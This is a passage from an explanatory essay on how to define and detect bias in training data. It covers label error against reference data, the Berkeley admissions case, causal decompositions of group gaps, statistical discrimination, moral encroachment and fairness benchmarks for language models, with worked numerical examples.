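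The same distortion appeared in text written by a model. In June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, generate 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience.

The study also shows that whether a pattern counts as an error depends on the standard of comparison. In photographs of celebrities with known birth dates on IMDb, a film and television database, women were 6.5 years younger than men. That difference is accurate for the photographs, and perhaps for the entertainment industry, but it becomes an error in the record if a developer uses the photographs to represent people in general.

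### When the reference data is wrong too

An obvious objection is that reference data is also a record, made by people with their own blind spots. If both sources contain errors, the comparison measures only the difference between them:

record − reference = (truth + record's error) − (truth + reference's error) = record's error − reference's error

The dating profiles overstate the height gap between the sexes by 2 cm. A researcher who checks them against a survey in which men exaggerate by 1 cm more than women will find only half of this distortion. If people exaggerate as much in the survey as on the website, the researcher will find none. Jacobs and Wallach warn of this "false sense of security" about COMPAS, whose scores would probably agree well with those of other tools that also rely on arrests.

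The objection applies to the health study, where the count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses. Patients with poor access to care are likely to have fewer of their illnesses diagnosed. If so, the count, like the cost label, understates Black patients' illness, and the true error in the cost label is larger than the study found. An imperfect reference can therefore still support a conclusion if someone can work out which way it errs.

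Using several references with different weaknesses helps more. Obermeyer and colleagues also had laboratory results and vital signs, which don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, although someone still has to order the tests. Black patients had higher average blood sugar (6.4% against 5.9% on the HbA1c test, which reflects the past few months) and higher systolic blood pressure (130.3 against 126.6), but almost the same level of LDL cholesterol. Guilbeault and colleagues measured age using human judges, computer vision and dates of birth. Human judges might underestimate women's ages, and a vision program might learn the same error from them, but dates of birth wouldn't contain it. Women in online images were younger than men by all three measures.

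To dismiss a result like this, a critic has to find a separate error in each source and explain why the errors all skew the result in the same direction. This is a strong reply to the objection if the sources are independent, but it fails if one cause affects them all, for example, if every available measure of crime came from the police.

### Merit, and accurate records of injustice

Some constructs may have no adequate reference. Many American school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced teacher in New York who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's ability hardly changes that much in a year, so we can see that something is wrong without reference data, but we can't tell what the right score is. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, got a low score despite excellent reviews from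 her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. The reviews seem more trustworthy than the score, but they are opinions, and reviewers can be prejudiced.

A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about what merit is. Someone who thinks good teaching means higher test results will choose different reference data from someone who thinks it means curious pupils. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, even when people frame them mathematically. Measurement can reveal errors in a label only after someone has decided what the label should mean.

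*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which describes methods used at Facebook, observes that papers on fairness commonly admit that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Methods that correct labels without reference data have to rely on assumptions, for example about the true rate in each group or the causes that produced the labels. Bakalar and colleagues note that such assumptions may not hold, and that in most cases nobody can verify the causal ones.

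The remaining objection is that comparison with outside facts shows no error in an accurate record of an unjust society. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that allocates healthcare and so affects a population's future health. If the present distribution of care is unjust, its developers might deliberately train it on data that shows the distribution they want. That data would be biased by a statistical standard so that the system could be unbiased by a moral one. Someone who equates bias with error in the record has to call the altered data biased and the accurate data unbiased.

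Jacobs and Wallach avoid this result by including the consequences of using a measurement in its validity, so testing validity partly means asking "What world do we wish to live in?" But bias is then no longer purely a matter of fact. Someone who believes it is can instead keep the word "bias" for errors and accept that accurate data may be unjust to use. This position is consistent and has a practical advantage, since a developer who finds an error knows what to correct, but it leaves open whether anyone may train on a dataset in which no errors are found.

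## The view that bias is the part of a group difference without a legitimate cause

On this view, researchers should divide a group gap by cause, accept the part that comes from legitimate factors and call the rest bias. Both loan files correctly record who got a loan, but only the one with prejudiced officers contains bias. In the other, women more often wanted the riskier product, which counts as a legitimate cause. Accurate data can therefore contain bias, but somebody has to decide which causes are legitimate and measure how much each one contributes.

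### Berkeley admissions

The classic example is the Berkeley graduate admissions case mentioned earlier. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications to 101 departments for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If admission had been unrelated to sex, 277 more women would have got in, a shortfall very unlikely to arise by chance.

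The departments made most of the decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four had a significant shortfall of women, totaling 26 women, while six had a significant shortfall of men, totaling 64 men. To allow for women's tendency to apply to departments that were harder to get into, the researchers multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there. This gave an expected total of 1,433 women. Berkeley had admitted 1,493, which was 60 more than expected.

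Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. The figures for the six largest departments show how it happens:

| Department | Men who applied | Share of men admitted | Women who applied | Share of women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
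| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Together, these departments admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) recalculates both rates as if men and women had spread their applications across the departments in the same way, and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all the women's lead comes from department A, where only 108 women applied. The same calculation for the other five departments gives about 33% for both sexes, so these figures are better evidence that there was no general bias against women than that there was one in their favour.

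Bickel and colleagues use "bias" for any association between sex and the decision that is too strong to be chance. They reserve "discrimination" for cases where an applicant's sex influenced the decision but had no bearing on their qualifications, which is close to what this view calls bias. They concluded that the committees had been fair on the whole, and that the gap came from upbringing and schooling, which had steered women towards fields with more competition for places, less funding and often poorer job prospects.

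### Explainable differences

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, turned this reasoning into a measurement for training data. They split the gap in two:

whole gap = explainable part + bad part

Somebody first chooses an explanatory attribute, such as the department or the loan product. The explainable part is the gap that would remain if men and women had the same approval rate within each category of that attribute:

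explainable part = sum over categories e of [P(e | man) − P(e | woman)] × P*(e)

P(e | man) is the share of men in category e, and P*(e) is the common approval rate in that category, which the researchers set halfway between the men's rate and the women's. In the loan file with two products, two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women wanted the car loan. The approval rate for both sexes was 80% for the car loan and 20% for the other product. The explainable part is (2/3 − 1/3) × 80 + (1/3 − 2/3) × 20 = 20 percentage points, which is the whole gap, so the bad part is zero.

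Žliobaitė and colleagues also invent a university where both parts are present:

| | Women who applied | Share of women accepted | Men who applied | Share of men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 15% | 200 | 25% |
| Computer science | 200 | 35% | 800 | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 19% of the women and 41% of the men, a gap of 22 points. The common rates are 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, so the explainable part is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40 = 12 points, which leaves 10 points of bad discrimination.

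The split depends on the choice of common rate. Medicine accepted 17% of all its applicants and computer science 43%. Using those as the common rates would make the explainable part 15.6 points and the bad part only 6.4. The researchers reject this option because most applicants to medicine are women, so discrimination against women lowers the programme's overall rate. Part of the discrimination would then count as a legitimate difference between programmes.

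To correct the data, Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, change the labels of borderline cases within each category until both sexes have the same acceptance rate in that category. Correcting the whole gap instead could do harm. In their example, many of the men applying for jobs are highly educated and few of the women are, so forcing equal overall acceptance rates would discriminate against the men.

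The choice of explanatory attribute matters even more. In Adult, a standard dataset about income, women worked 14% fewer hours a week than men and earned 64% less. Differences in hours seem a fair reason for some of the gap. But the family relationship column also explains a large part of it, and two of its values are "wife" and "husband", which practically record a person's sex. The formula doesn't rule out that column. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* leaves the choice to the law or to experts, and *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a survey, also treats the choice as dependent on the domain. Conditional demographic disparity, which also compares groups within categories, requires the same choice.

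### Searching past decisions

So far, somebody already had an explanation in mind. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini search a file of past decisions for discrimination. According to *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from MPI-SWS, the search starts with the file, a list of groups that may have suffered discrimination, and a criterion for what counts as discrimination. It returns the records that meet the criterion.

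The method that the same three researchers introduced in 2008 looks for rules such as "if the applicant is a woman, the lender refuses". The confidence of a rule is the share of matching cases in which it holds, here 180 of 300 women, or 60%. The lender refused 420 of all 900 applicants, or 47%, so the ratio of the women's refusal rate to the overall rate is 60/47, or about 1.3. In the two-product history, however, the lender refused 80% of all business loan applicants and 80% of the women who applied for those loans, so the ratio is exactly 1. A program can calculate this ratio for every combination of product, branch, age group and so on, and list those where it exceeds a chosen limit.

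A search this wide will also find patterns that are due to luck. At Berkeley, the department with the strongest bias against women had a result that chance would produce only 69 times in 100,000. But Bickel and colleagues had tested 85 departments, so the probability that at least one would have a result this extreme by chance was about 57 in 1,000. A rule search may test thousands of combinations, which makes such chance findings more likely.

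Situation testing starts from a single person. In its legal form, investigators compare pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini adapted it to data in 2011 by comparing a person with the most similar records in each group. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose loan application a bank refuses. She has a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The other numbers in the next two paragraphs are invented.

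The tester first needs a measure of similarity. A common one divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range in the file, then averages the results. If salaries span 100,000 and balances span 50,000, a man with a salary of 38,000 and a balance of 6,048 differs from the woman by 0.03 on salary and 0.02 on balance, so his distance from her is 0.025. The calculation leaves out sex and the bank's decision.

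The tester then finds the 20 women and the 20 men closest to her. Suppose the bank refused 16 of the women (80%) and 9 of the men (45%), a difference of 0.35. With so few people, some of that could be luck, so the tester calculates a lower limit at 95% confidence:

0.35 − 1.645 × √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.55)/20) ≈ 0.12

The limit is above zero, so the test flags her case as potential discrimination. The bank can still contest that in court.

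The result depends on the distance measure. A plain average treats salary and balance as equally important, though the bank may care far more about one of them. According to *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024), Lenders and Calders built a program that learns the weights from the data.

### Causal graphs and imagined changes

Situation testing compares the woman with men who have the same salary. If she earns less because she is a woman, that comparison may understate the bank's bias. To deal with such cases, researchers draw causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A graph for Berkeley would have an arrow from sex to admission for any direct effect of an applicant's sex on the committee's decision. It would also have an arrow from sex to department and another from department to admission, which together represent an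 indirect effect. Zhang, Wu and Wu measure the effects along such paths separately in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, so that they can remove the discriminatory ones from historical data before anyone trains a model on it.

Plečko and Bareinboim's decomposition adds a spurious part, which comes from a common cause of the protected attribute and the outcome. For example, people in one region may be more likely to belong to a certain religion and also more likely to be poor. With m for men, w for women and Y for admission, the decomposition is:

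gap = direct part + indirect part + spurious part

P(Y | m) − P(Y | w) = [P(Y(m, Dw) | w) − P(Y | w)] + [P(Y(m, Dm) | w) − P(Y(m, Dw) | w)] + [P(Y | m) − P(Y(m, Dm) | w)]

Here Y(m, Dw) is the result a woman would get if the committees treated her as a man but she still applied to the department she chose as a woman. In Y(m, Dm), she also applies where she would have applied as a man. (Plečko and Bareinboim write the last two parts as changes in the opposite direction and subtract them, which gives the same total.)

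In the invented university, if women stayed in their own programmes but faced the men's acceptance rates, their overall rate would be 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 45 = 29% instead of 19%, so the direct part is 10 points. If they also chose programmes as men do, their rate would rise to 41%, so the indirect part is 12 points. The spurious part is zero because nothing in the example affects both sex and admission. This split matches the one from Žliobaitė and colleagues' method because the men's acceptance rate is 10 points higher in both programmes. If that lead were larger in one programme than in the other, the two methods would give different splits. The direct part weights each programme's lead by the share of women who applied there, while the bad part weights it by the average of the men's and women's shares.

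Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the same kind of reasoning to one person. A model is counterfactually fair if it would have made the same decision about that person had their protected attribute been different. To calculate this, Alvarez and Ruggieri use a graph in which sex affects salary, and both affect the account balance. The equations for salary and balance each include a remainder for everything else about the applicant. The researcher works out the woman's remainders from her actual figures, changes her sex in the equations, and then recalculates her salary and balance with the same remainders. As a man, she would have a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. If the bank's model would approve that man, its refusal of the woman is not counterfactually fair.

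Alvarez and Ruggieri combine this with situation testing by comparing the women nearest to the applicant with the men nearest to her imagined male counterpart. On synthetic and real data, their method found more potential discrimination than ordinary situation testing, as expected when the counterpart is richer than the applicant. Whether the extra cases are discrimination depends on whether a bank may rely on salaries that sex has affected.

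Under the basic form of counterfactual fairness, every path from the protected attribute to the decision is unfair. Berkeley's admissions would also be unfair by this definition if an applicant's sex influenced her choice of department. Other definitions allow exceptions. In *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) let a business name the features it critically needs, and separate the discrimination those features can account for from the rest.

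### An experiment that sets the cause

The most convincing way to establish a cause is to assign it at random. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly gave each of almost 5,000 invented résumés a name common among either white or Black Americans, then sent the résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

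The difference of 3.2 percentage points is about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. Differences in qualifications can't explain it either, because random assignment gave both sets of names equally good résumés on average. The employers must have reacted to the names, though a name may also suggest a person's social class. The experiment did not measure indirect effects, such as the effect of race on who gets a good education.

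Nobody can run this experiment on a file of past decisions, because the names in it didn't vary independently of the qualifications. But a lender could run it on its loan officers before using their decisions as labels, by giving them identical applications with different names.

### Legitimate factors that result from discrimination

A factor can explain a gap and still be a product of discrimination. Comparing men's and women's admission rates within departments treats choice of department as a legitimate cause of the gap, yet Bickel and colleagues thought that schooling had restricted women's choices. They warned that fair admissions don't show that the rest of education is fair. Holding department fixed is right for checking whether a university's admissions committees discriminate, but not for checking whether women had an equal chance of reaching graduate school.

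If the lender had made business loans hard to get because mostly women wanted them, the formula would still put the bad part at zero. Žliobaitė and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that past discrimination was based directly on sex. That assumption is often doubtful. They themselves describe a lawsuit against a large consultancy firm that had turned down job candidates with criminal records. Criminal records were correlated with race in the data, and as the Seattle drug arrests showed, such records can partly reflect where the police concentrate.

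Causal theorists can reply that using a causal graph doesn't require treating every influence that passes through a factor as legitimate. They can draw one path from sex to department through discouragement at school and another through personal interest, and call only the path through school unfair. This improves on holding department fixed, but an admissions file has a single column for department, which combines the effects of both paths. To separate them, a researcher would need data on the applicants' schooling and agreement from others on which influences were unfair.

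### Factors that nobody recorded

Leaving out a relevant factor can mislead just as badly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a department, and 40 of the men and 80 of the women are strong candidates. The committee admits every strong man but only half of the strong women. Someone without data on the candidates' strength would see 40 men and 40 women admitted and find no gap. The conclusion about Berkeley has this weakness, because Bickel and colleagues had to assume that men and women applying in the same field were equally qualified.

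Hinnefeld and colleagues, who tested the six fairness metrics, describe the search for label bias as a problem of inferring causes from observational data, where researchers can make errors by leaving factors out or wrongly including them. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that their graph has no hidden common causes, which they admit is difficult to test. They defend the assumption by saying that they expect the file to hold all the relevant information the bank's model used. That expectation is reasonable when a model made the decisions, but training labels often come from people, who may have reacted to an applicant's manner or to a document that nobody kept.

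Researchers can still calculate how far a conclusion would shift if their assumptions were wrong. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) propose such checks alongside a method that uses an auxiliary variable to recover the decisions people deserved. The checks can't determine whether the hidden factor exists.

### Whether race can change on its own

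Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu reject the question on which much of this work rests. Zhang, Ying and Miao report that an American appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2018 that a person's race could not be different while the rest of their life stayed the same, because race is a social category, and people's neighbourhoods, schools and treatment by others are part of what it means to belong to it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a similar argument about sex in 2020.

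Alvarez and Ruggieri accept much of this criticism of ordinary situation testing, which changes the applicant's sex but not her salary. But they argue that the critics overlook that a properly specified causal model also adjusts every feature the attribute affects, as it did when the woman's salary rose to 50,796.

This answers the objection about holding everything else fixed, but not the more basic objection that the model treats sex and salary as separate variables, with sex affecting salary. If lower pay is part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, and not an effect of being one, then it makes no sense to change sex first and calculate the salary afterwards.

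Causal theorists can avoid this problem by asking a narrower question. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only the names on résumés, which requires no theory of race. The result shows that employers treated otherwise similar résumés differently, whatever one thinks race is. In a dataset of real people, however, the researcher has to decide which other features would have been different if a person's race had been different, and Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that no ground truth exists for that choice. They describe the causal model as an agreed view of the problem that stakeholders and experts should help draw up, and they accept that it may not be the only view or the correct one.

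## The view that an accurate pattern can still be wrong to use

Suppose the lender has found no errors in its file, and everyone agrees on what caused the gap between men and women. The lender still has to decide whether its model may treat applicants differently because of an accurate fact about their group. Some researchers think refusing to use such facts often hurts the people it is meant to protect. Others think using them can wrong a person even when the statistics are right.

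### Statistical discrimination

Statistical discrimination means using a visible characteristic, such as sex or race, to estimate something harder to observe, such as skill. It doesn't require prejudice. The economist Edmund Phelps described one version in 1972, and Kenneth Arrow described another in 1973.

In Phelps's version, an employer tests job applicants. Each score is the applicant's true skill plus a random error, so an unusually high score probably owes something to luck. The employer therefore moves each estimate towards the average of the applicant's group. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

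estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of error)

Suppose average skill is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and that skill and test errors both have a standard deviation of 10. Then w is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. Two applicants, one from each group, both score 70:

applicant from A: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65

applicant from B: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60

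If the test had errors of 5 instead of 10, w would rise to 0.8 and the estimates would be 68 and 66. Group membership affects the estimates most when the employer knows little about the individual.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, point out that the formula is an ordinary least-squares regression. A learning program with access to the group column would learn it even if nobody intended to discriminate. They deny that the result is discrimination in the economic sense, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They also question whether anybody can be judged purely as an individual, since a test score also groups a person with everyone who got that score. But by their algebra, if two people both have a true skill of 70, the employer will on average rate the one from A at 65 and the one from B at 60.

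A gap can appear even if both groups are equally skilled. Suppose the average is 60 in each, but the test is more precise for A (w = 0.8) than for B (w = 0.5). A score of 70 gives an estimate of 68 for A and 65 for B. A score of 50 gives 52 for A and 55 for B, so low scorers from B gain. But if the employer hires only people with an estimate of at least 66, applicants from A need a score of 67.5 and those from B need 72. With bell-shaped distributions, the employer hires about 25% of A and 20% of B. Fang and Moro describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which scarce jobs go mostly to the group that employers can assess more precisely.

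In Arrow's version, the groups start out the same. Suppose job training would cost 20% of workers in each group $500, 60% of them $3,000 and the rest $10,000. Employers expect most members of A to have trained, so they offer A's trained workers an extra $5,000. They expect few members of B to have trained, and finding one who has would take a lot of testing, so they offer B's trained workers only an extra $1,000. Training is then worth its cost for 80% of A and 20% of B, which confirms what the employers expected. *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*, by Coate and Loury, calls such a stereotype a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

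A dataset that accurately recorded these workers' skills would pass any check against outside facts. Yet the employers created the difference in skills, and a model trained on the data would help maintain it. Fang and Moro report that in most theoretical models the unequal outcome remains possible even when employers meet a hiring quota, so a temporary quota might not break the cycle.

### The case for using accurate patterns

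Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes if they help, and then apply one threshold to everybody. The threshold comes from the costs and benefits of the decision. A judge who decides whether to detain a defendant before trial should do so when

risk of a crime ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing the crime

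If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold for detention is a 50% risk. Two defendants with the same risk get the same treatment, whatever their group.

A rule like this usually produces different error rates for different groups. In an invented example, a clinic tests everyone whose risk of a disease is at least 50%, and its risk estimates are perfectly accurate.

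| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 50 | 20 |
| People with a 10% risk | 50 | 80 |
| Healthy people the clinic tests | 20 | 8 |
| All healthy people | 65 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 10% |

The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the clinic tests. It is three times as high in A, although the clinic applies the same standard to both groups, because more people in A are at high risk. To bring A's rate down to 10% without changing anything for B, the clinic would have to turn away about 34 of the 50 high-risk people in A. Fairness in the sense of a common standard depends on how the clinic treats people at the threshold, while error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

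An expanded version of the paper by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) gives an example from survey data on about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. If doctors screen everybody with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would need thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. They would then miss some Asian Americans at fairly high risk and test some white Americans who don't need it, leaving members of both groups worse off. The paper proves that, for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that maximises the benefit to patients also equalises screening rates or false positive rates.

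Leaving the protected attribute out of a model can cause similar harm. At the same age and body mass index, Asian Americans are more likely than white Americans to have diabetes. A model without race therefore underestimates their risk, and a nominal risk threshold of 1.5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. The COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, do not account for sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that among people with a score of seven, about 55% of the women and 65% of the men reoffended. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who relied on the scores would be stricter with women than with men who were equally likely to reoffend.

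A model can reach equal error rates by becoming less accurate for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel took a model of violent reoffending in Broward County and gradually made its scores for Black defendants less informative by averaging the scores of high-risk and low-risk people. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. A judge using those scores would choose which Black defendants to detain largely by chance, rather than detaining the most dangerous.

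In the same data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past social and economic discrimination produced such differences, but think it is misleading to call training data "unfair for accurately identifying existing statistical patterns". The diabetes example supports their view better than this one, because rearrests are an imperfect record of crime, as the Seattle study of drug arrests showed. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider arrests for violence less distorted than arrests for minor drug offences.

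Their defence doesn't cover every accurate pattern. They imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and so bases its scores only on postal district. Within each district, Black and white applicants default equally often, so the scores are correct on average for both groups. But because the bank ignores incomes and credit histories, it turns away Black applicants who would have repaid. A model of the two-product loan file that used sex but not product would have the same fault, since it would underrate women who wanted car loans.

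### The case that accurate generalisations can wrong people

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat-check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. He was one of the club's few Black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were Black. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that the woman had good evidence for her guess that he was an attendant.

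Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* gives numbers for a similar case. A club has 500 guests, of whom five are Black, and 50 staff, all of whom are Black. The chance that a Black man in the lobby works there is 50/55, or 91%. Most people would consider a 91% chance of rain a good reason to believe it will rain, but assuming the man is staff because he is Black seems racist. Gendler concluded that people in such situations must either ignore relevant evidence or believe something they morally ought not to.

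Defenders of moral encroachment try to escape this dilemma. They argue that how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake. On a simple version, a person may believe a claim p on evidence E only if

P(p | E) ≥ t

where the threshold t rises with the stakes. Basu compares this with a waiter who is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts. That is enough for a diner who merely dislikes nuts, but not for one with a deadly allergy, although both have the same evidence. In the club, the risk is of wronging the man. Basu holds that the belief itself can wrong him, even if nobody acts on it, and notes that raising the 91% would not make the belief seem acceptable.

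Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, focuses on what happens when someone stops considering that they might be wrong. Bolinger calls this accepting a claim. One of her tests is whether the best action on the present evidence is the same as it would be if the claim were certain. Suppose handing the ticket to an attendant is worth 1 to the woman, insulting a guest costs 50, and looking for someone in uniform is worth 0. These values are invented. The expected value of handing over the ticket is

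0.91 × 1 − 0.09 × 50 ≈ −3.6

She should look for a uniform. If she were certain that the man was an attendant, she should hand him the ticket. She therefore isn't entitled to ignore the 9% chance that he isn't one.

Bolinger doesn't think a higher probability would always be enough. If one company owns 90% of a town's buses, that alone seems too little to hold it liable for an accident, yet testimony from a witness who is right 80% of the time might be enough. The evidence has to give a reason to dismiss the possibility of error in the particular case. Mistakes based on race also fall repeatedly on the same people. Franklin would meet this assumption in many places, and Bolinger argues that such errors add up to a serious wrong.

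According to Basu, Sarah Moss holds a related view, that forgetting an individual may be an exception to the statistic is both a moral and an epistemic failing. Basu objects that this doesn't explain why some statistical beliefs seem harmless. Her own answer is that beliefs can wrong the people they are about, but not objects.

Jessie Munton's *Beyond accuracy* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on moral stakes. It distinguishes whether a statistic is accurate from whether it can be extended to cases nobody has observed. In Arrow's example, it is true that 20% of group B have trained, but false that only 20% would train if employers offered them the same pay as group A. Someone who treats the 20% figure as a lasting fact about the group is making a factual mistake, even though the figure is accurate.

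One objection to moral encroachment is that it conflicts with evidentialism, which Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* describes as the view that only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified. An evidentialist can accept that the woman in the club behaved badly and still hold that her estimate was correct. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* raises a different objection, that high moral stakes would make some racial generalisations easier to justify rather than harder.

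### Where the two sides disagree

The diabetes model and the woman in the club both rely on an accurate generalisation about race, but they use it differently. A doctor who offers an Asian American patient a blood test is still finding out whether the patient is ill, and an unnecessary test takes little more than an appointment. The woman in the club treated her assumption about the man as fact, and he was the one harmed by her mistake.

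Many automated decisions resemble the club more than the clinic. A score of 91% allows for the possibility of error, but a decision based on a cut-off may not, as when the 0.5 rule rejected all 300 women in the loan file. Detention is harsher still. In an illustration by Corbett-Davies and Goel, the detention threshold is 25%, so a defendant just above it has almost a 75% chance of not committing the crime, but once in jail can't show that the prediction was wrong.

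Their best reply is that ignoring sex doesn't mean judging a defendant as an individual. A COMPAS score that leaves out sex is still based on group statistics, but a woman's group now includes men, who reoffend more. Moral encroachment is therefore a better argument for gathering evidence about the person, or for raising the threshold for everybody, than for removing a variable from the data.

The argument from past injustice also depends on how the pattern is used. The club's membership practices produced the 91%, and acting on it helps keep Black members unwelcome. Hiring and lending decisions can maintain gaps in the same way, by denying people the experience or credit history that would change the figures. By contrast, diabetes screening doesn't make anyone more likely to get diabetes. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves allow that a bank might set different lending standards for different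 groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that race-specific scores could encourage false ideas about inherent differences, and that the benefits of leaving race out may sometimes outweigh the loss of accuracy.

These disputes would be easier to settle if people who called a system biased explained what harm they meant. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. They found that the papers' reasons for concern were often vague or inconsistent, and that the methods for measuring bias matched those reasons poorly. They recommend that researchers state which behaviours of a system are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. A finding that "nurse" lies close to "woman" meets none of these requirements on its own. A researcher would have to add, for example, that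 a recruitment program will rank male nurses lower and that they will miss out on jobs as a result.

### Testing whether models know when groups differ

In 2024, Google apologised after its Gemini model produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that a system can fail by treating groups alike. The paper reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups.

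They sort such tests by what the right answer depends on. A descriptive question has a factual answer, such as which racial group is overrepresented in an occupation. The answer to a normative question depends on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. A correlation test measures associations, for instance by having a model complete "The woman worked as", without specifying whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be. The same criticism applies to the WEAT, because its effect size includes no standard for what the association should be.

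Wang and colleagues built four descriptive and four normative tests, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One legal question concerns a shop that bans headwear and interviews applicants who wear a baseball cap or a hijab. American law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the shop may refuse the cap but not the hijab.

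The researchers score each model in two ways:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none is called for)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and also distinguishes them in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. Random guessing would give about one-third on both measures.

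The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Models with better general knowledge had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. All ten are now old, so current models may do better.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models instructions meant to reduce bias, such as to avoid stereotypes or to answer as if they didn't know anyone's protected characteristics. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, with the one exception being a test about religious persecution and asylum. The drop was largest on questions about values, but it also occurred on questions of fact. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention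 to group differences raised difference awareness on the questions about values, but the models also began to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

The factual results are the stronger evidence, because anyone can check an answer against labour statistics. The normative tests depend on contestable values, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. One test is based on the premise that affirmative action is needed to correct past discrimination in employment, so someone who rejects that premise would mark the same answers differently. The researchers therefore advise against averaging the eight scores and let users choose the tests that suit their purpose.

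### What this means for checking data

Before training the intended model, a developer can measure whether a protected attribute improves predictions beyond what the other features provide. In the two-product loan file, sex adds no information once the lender knows the product, so leaving it out doesn't reduce accuracy. In the diabetes data, race adds information beyond what age and body mass index provide.

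That measurement doesn't determine whether a model may use race. A clinic could use the diabetes figures to offer blood tests to people whose illness doctors would otherwise miss, while an insurer could use the same figures to charge those people more. Whoever checks the dataset therefore needs to know what the model will be used for.

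## What a dataset can and cannot reveal by itself

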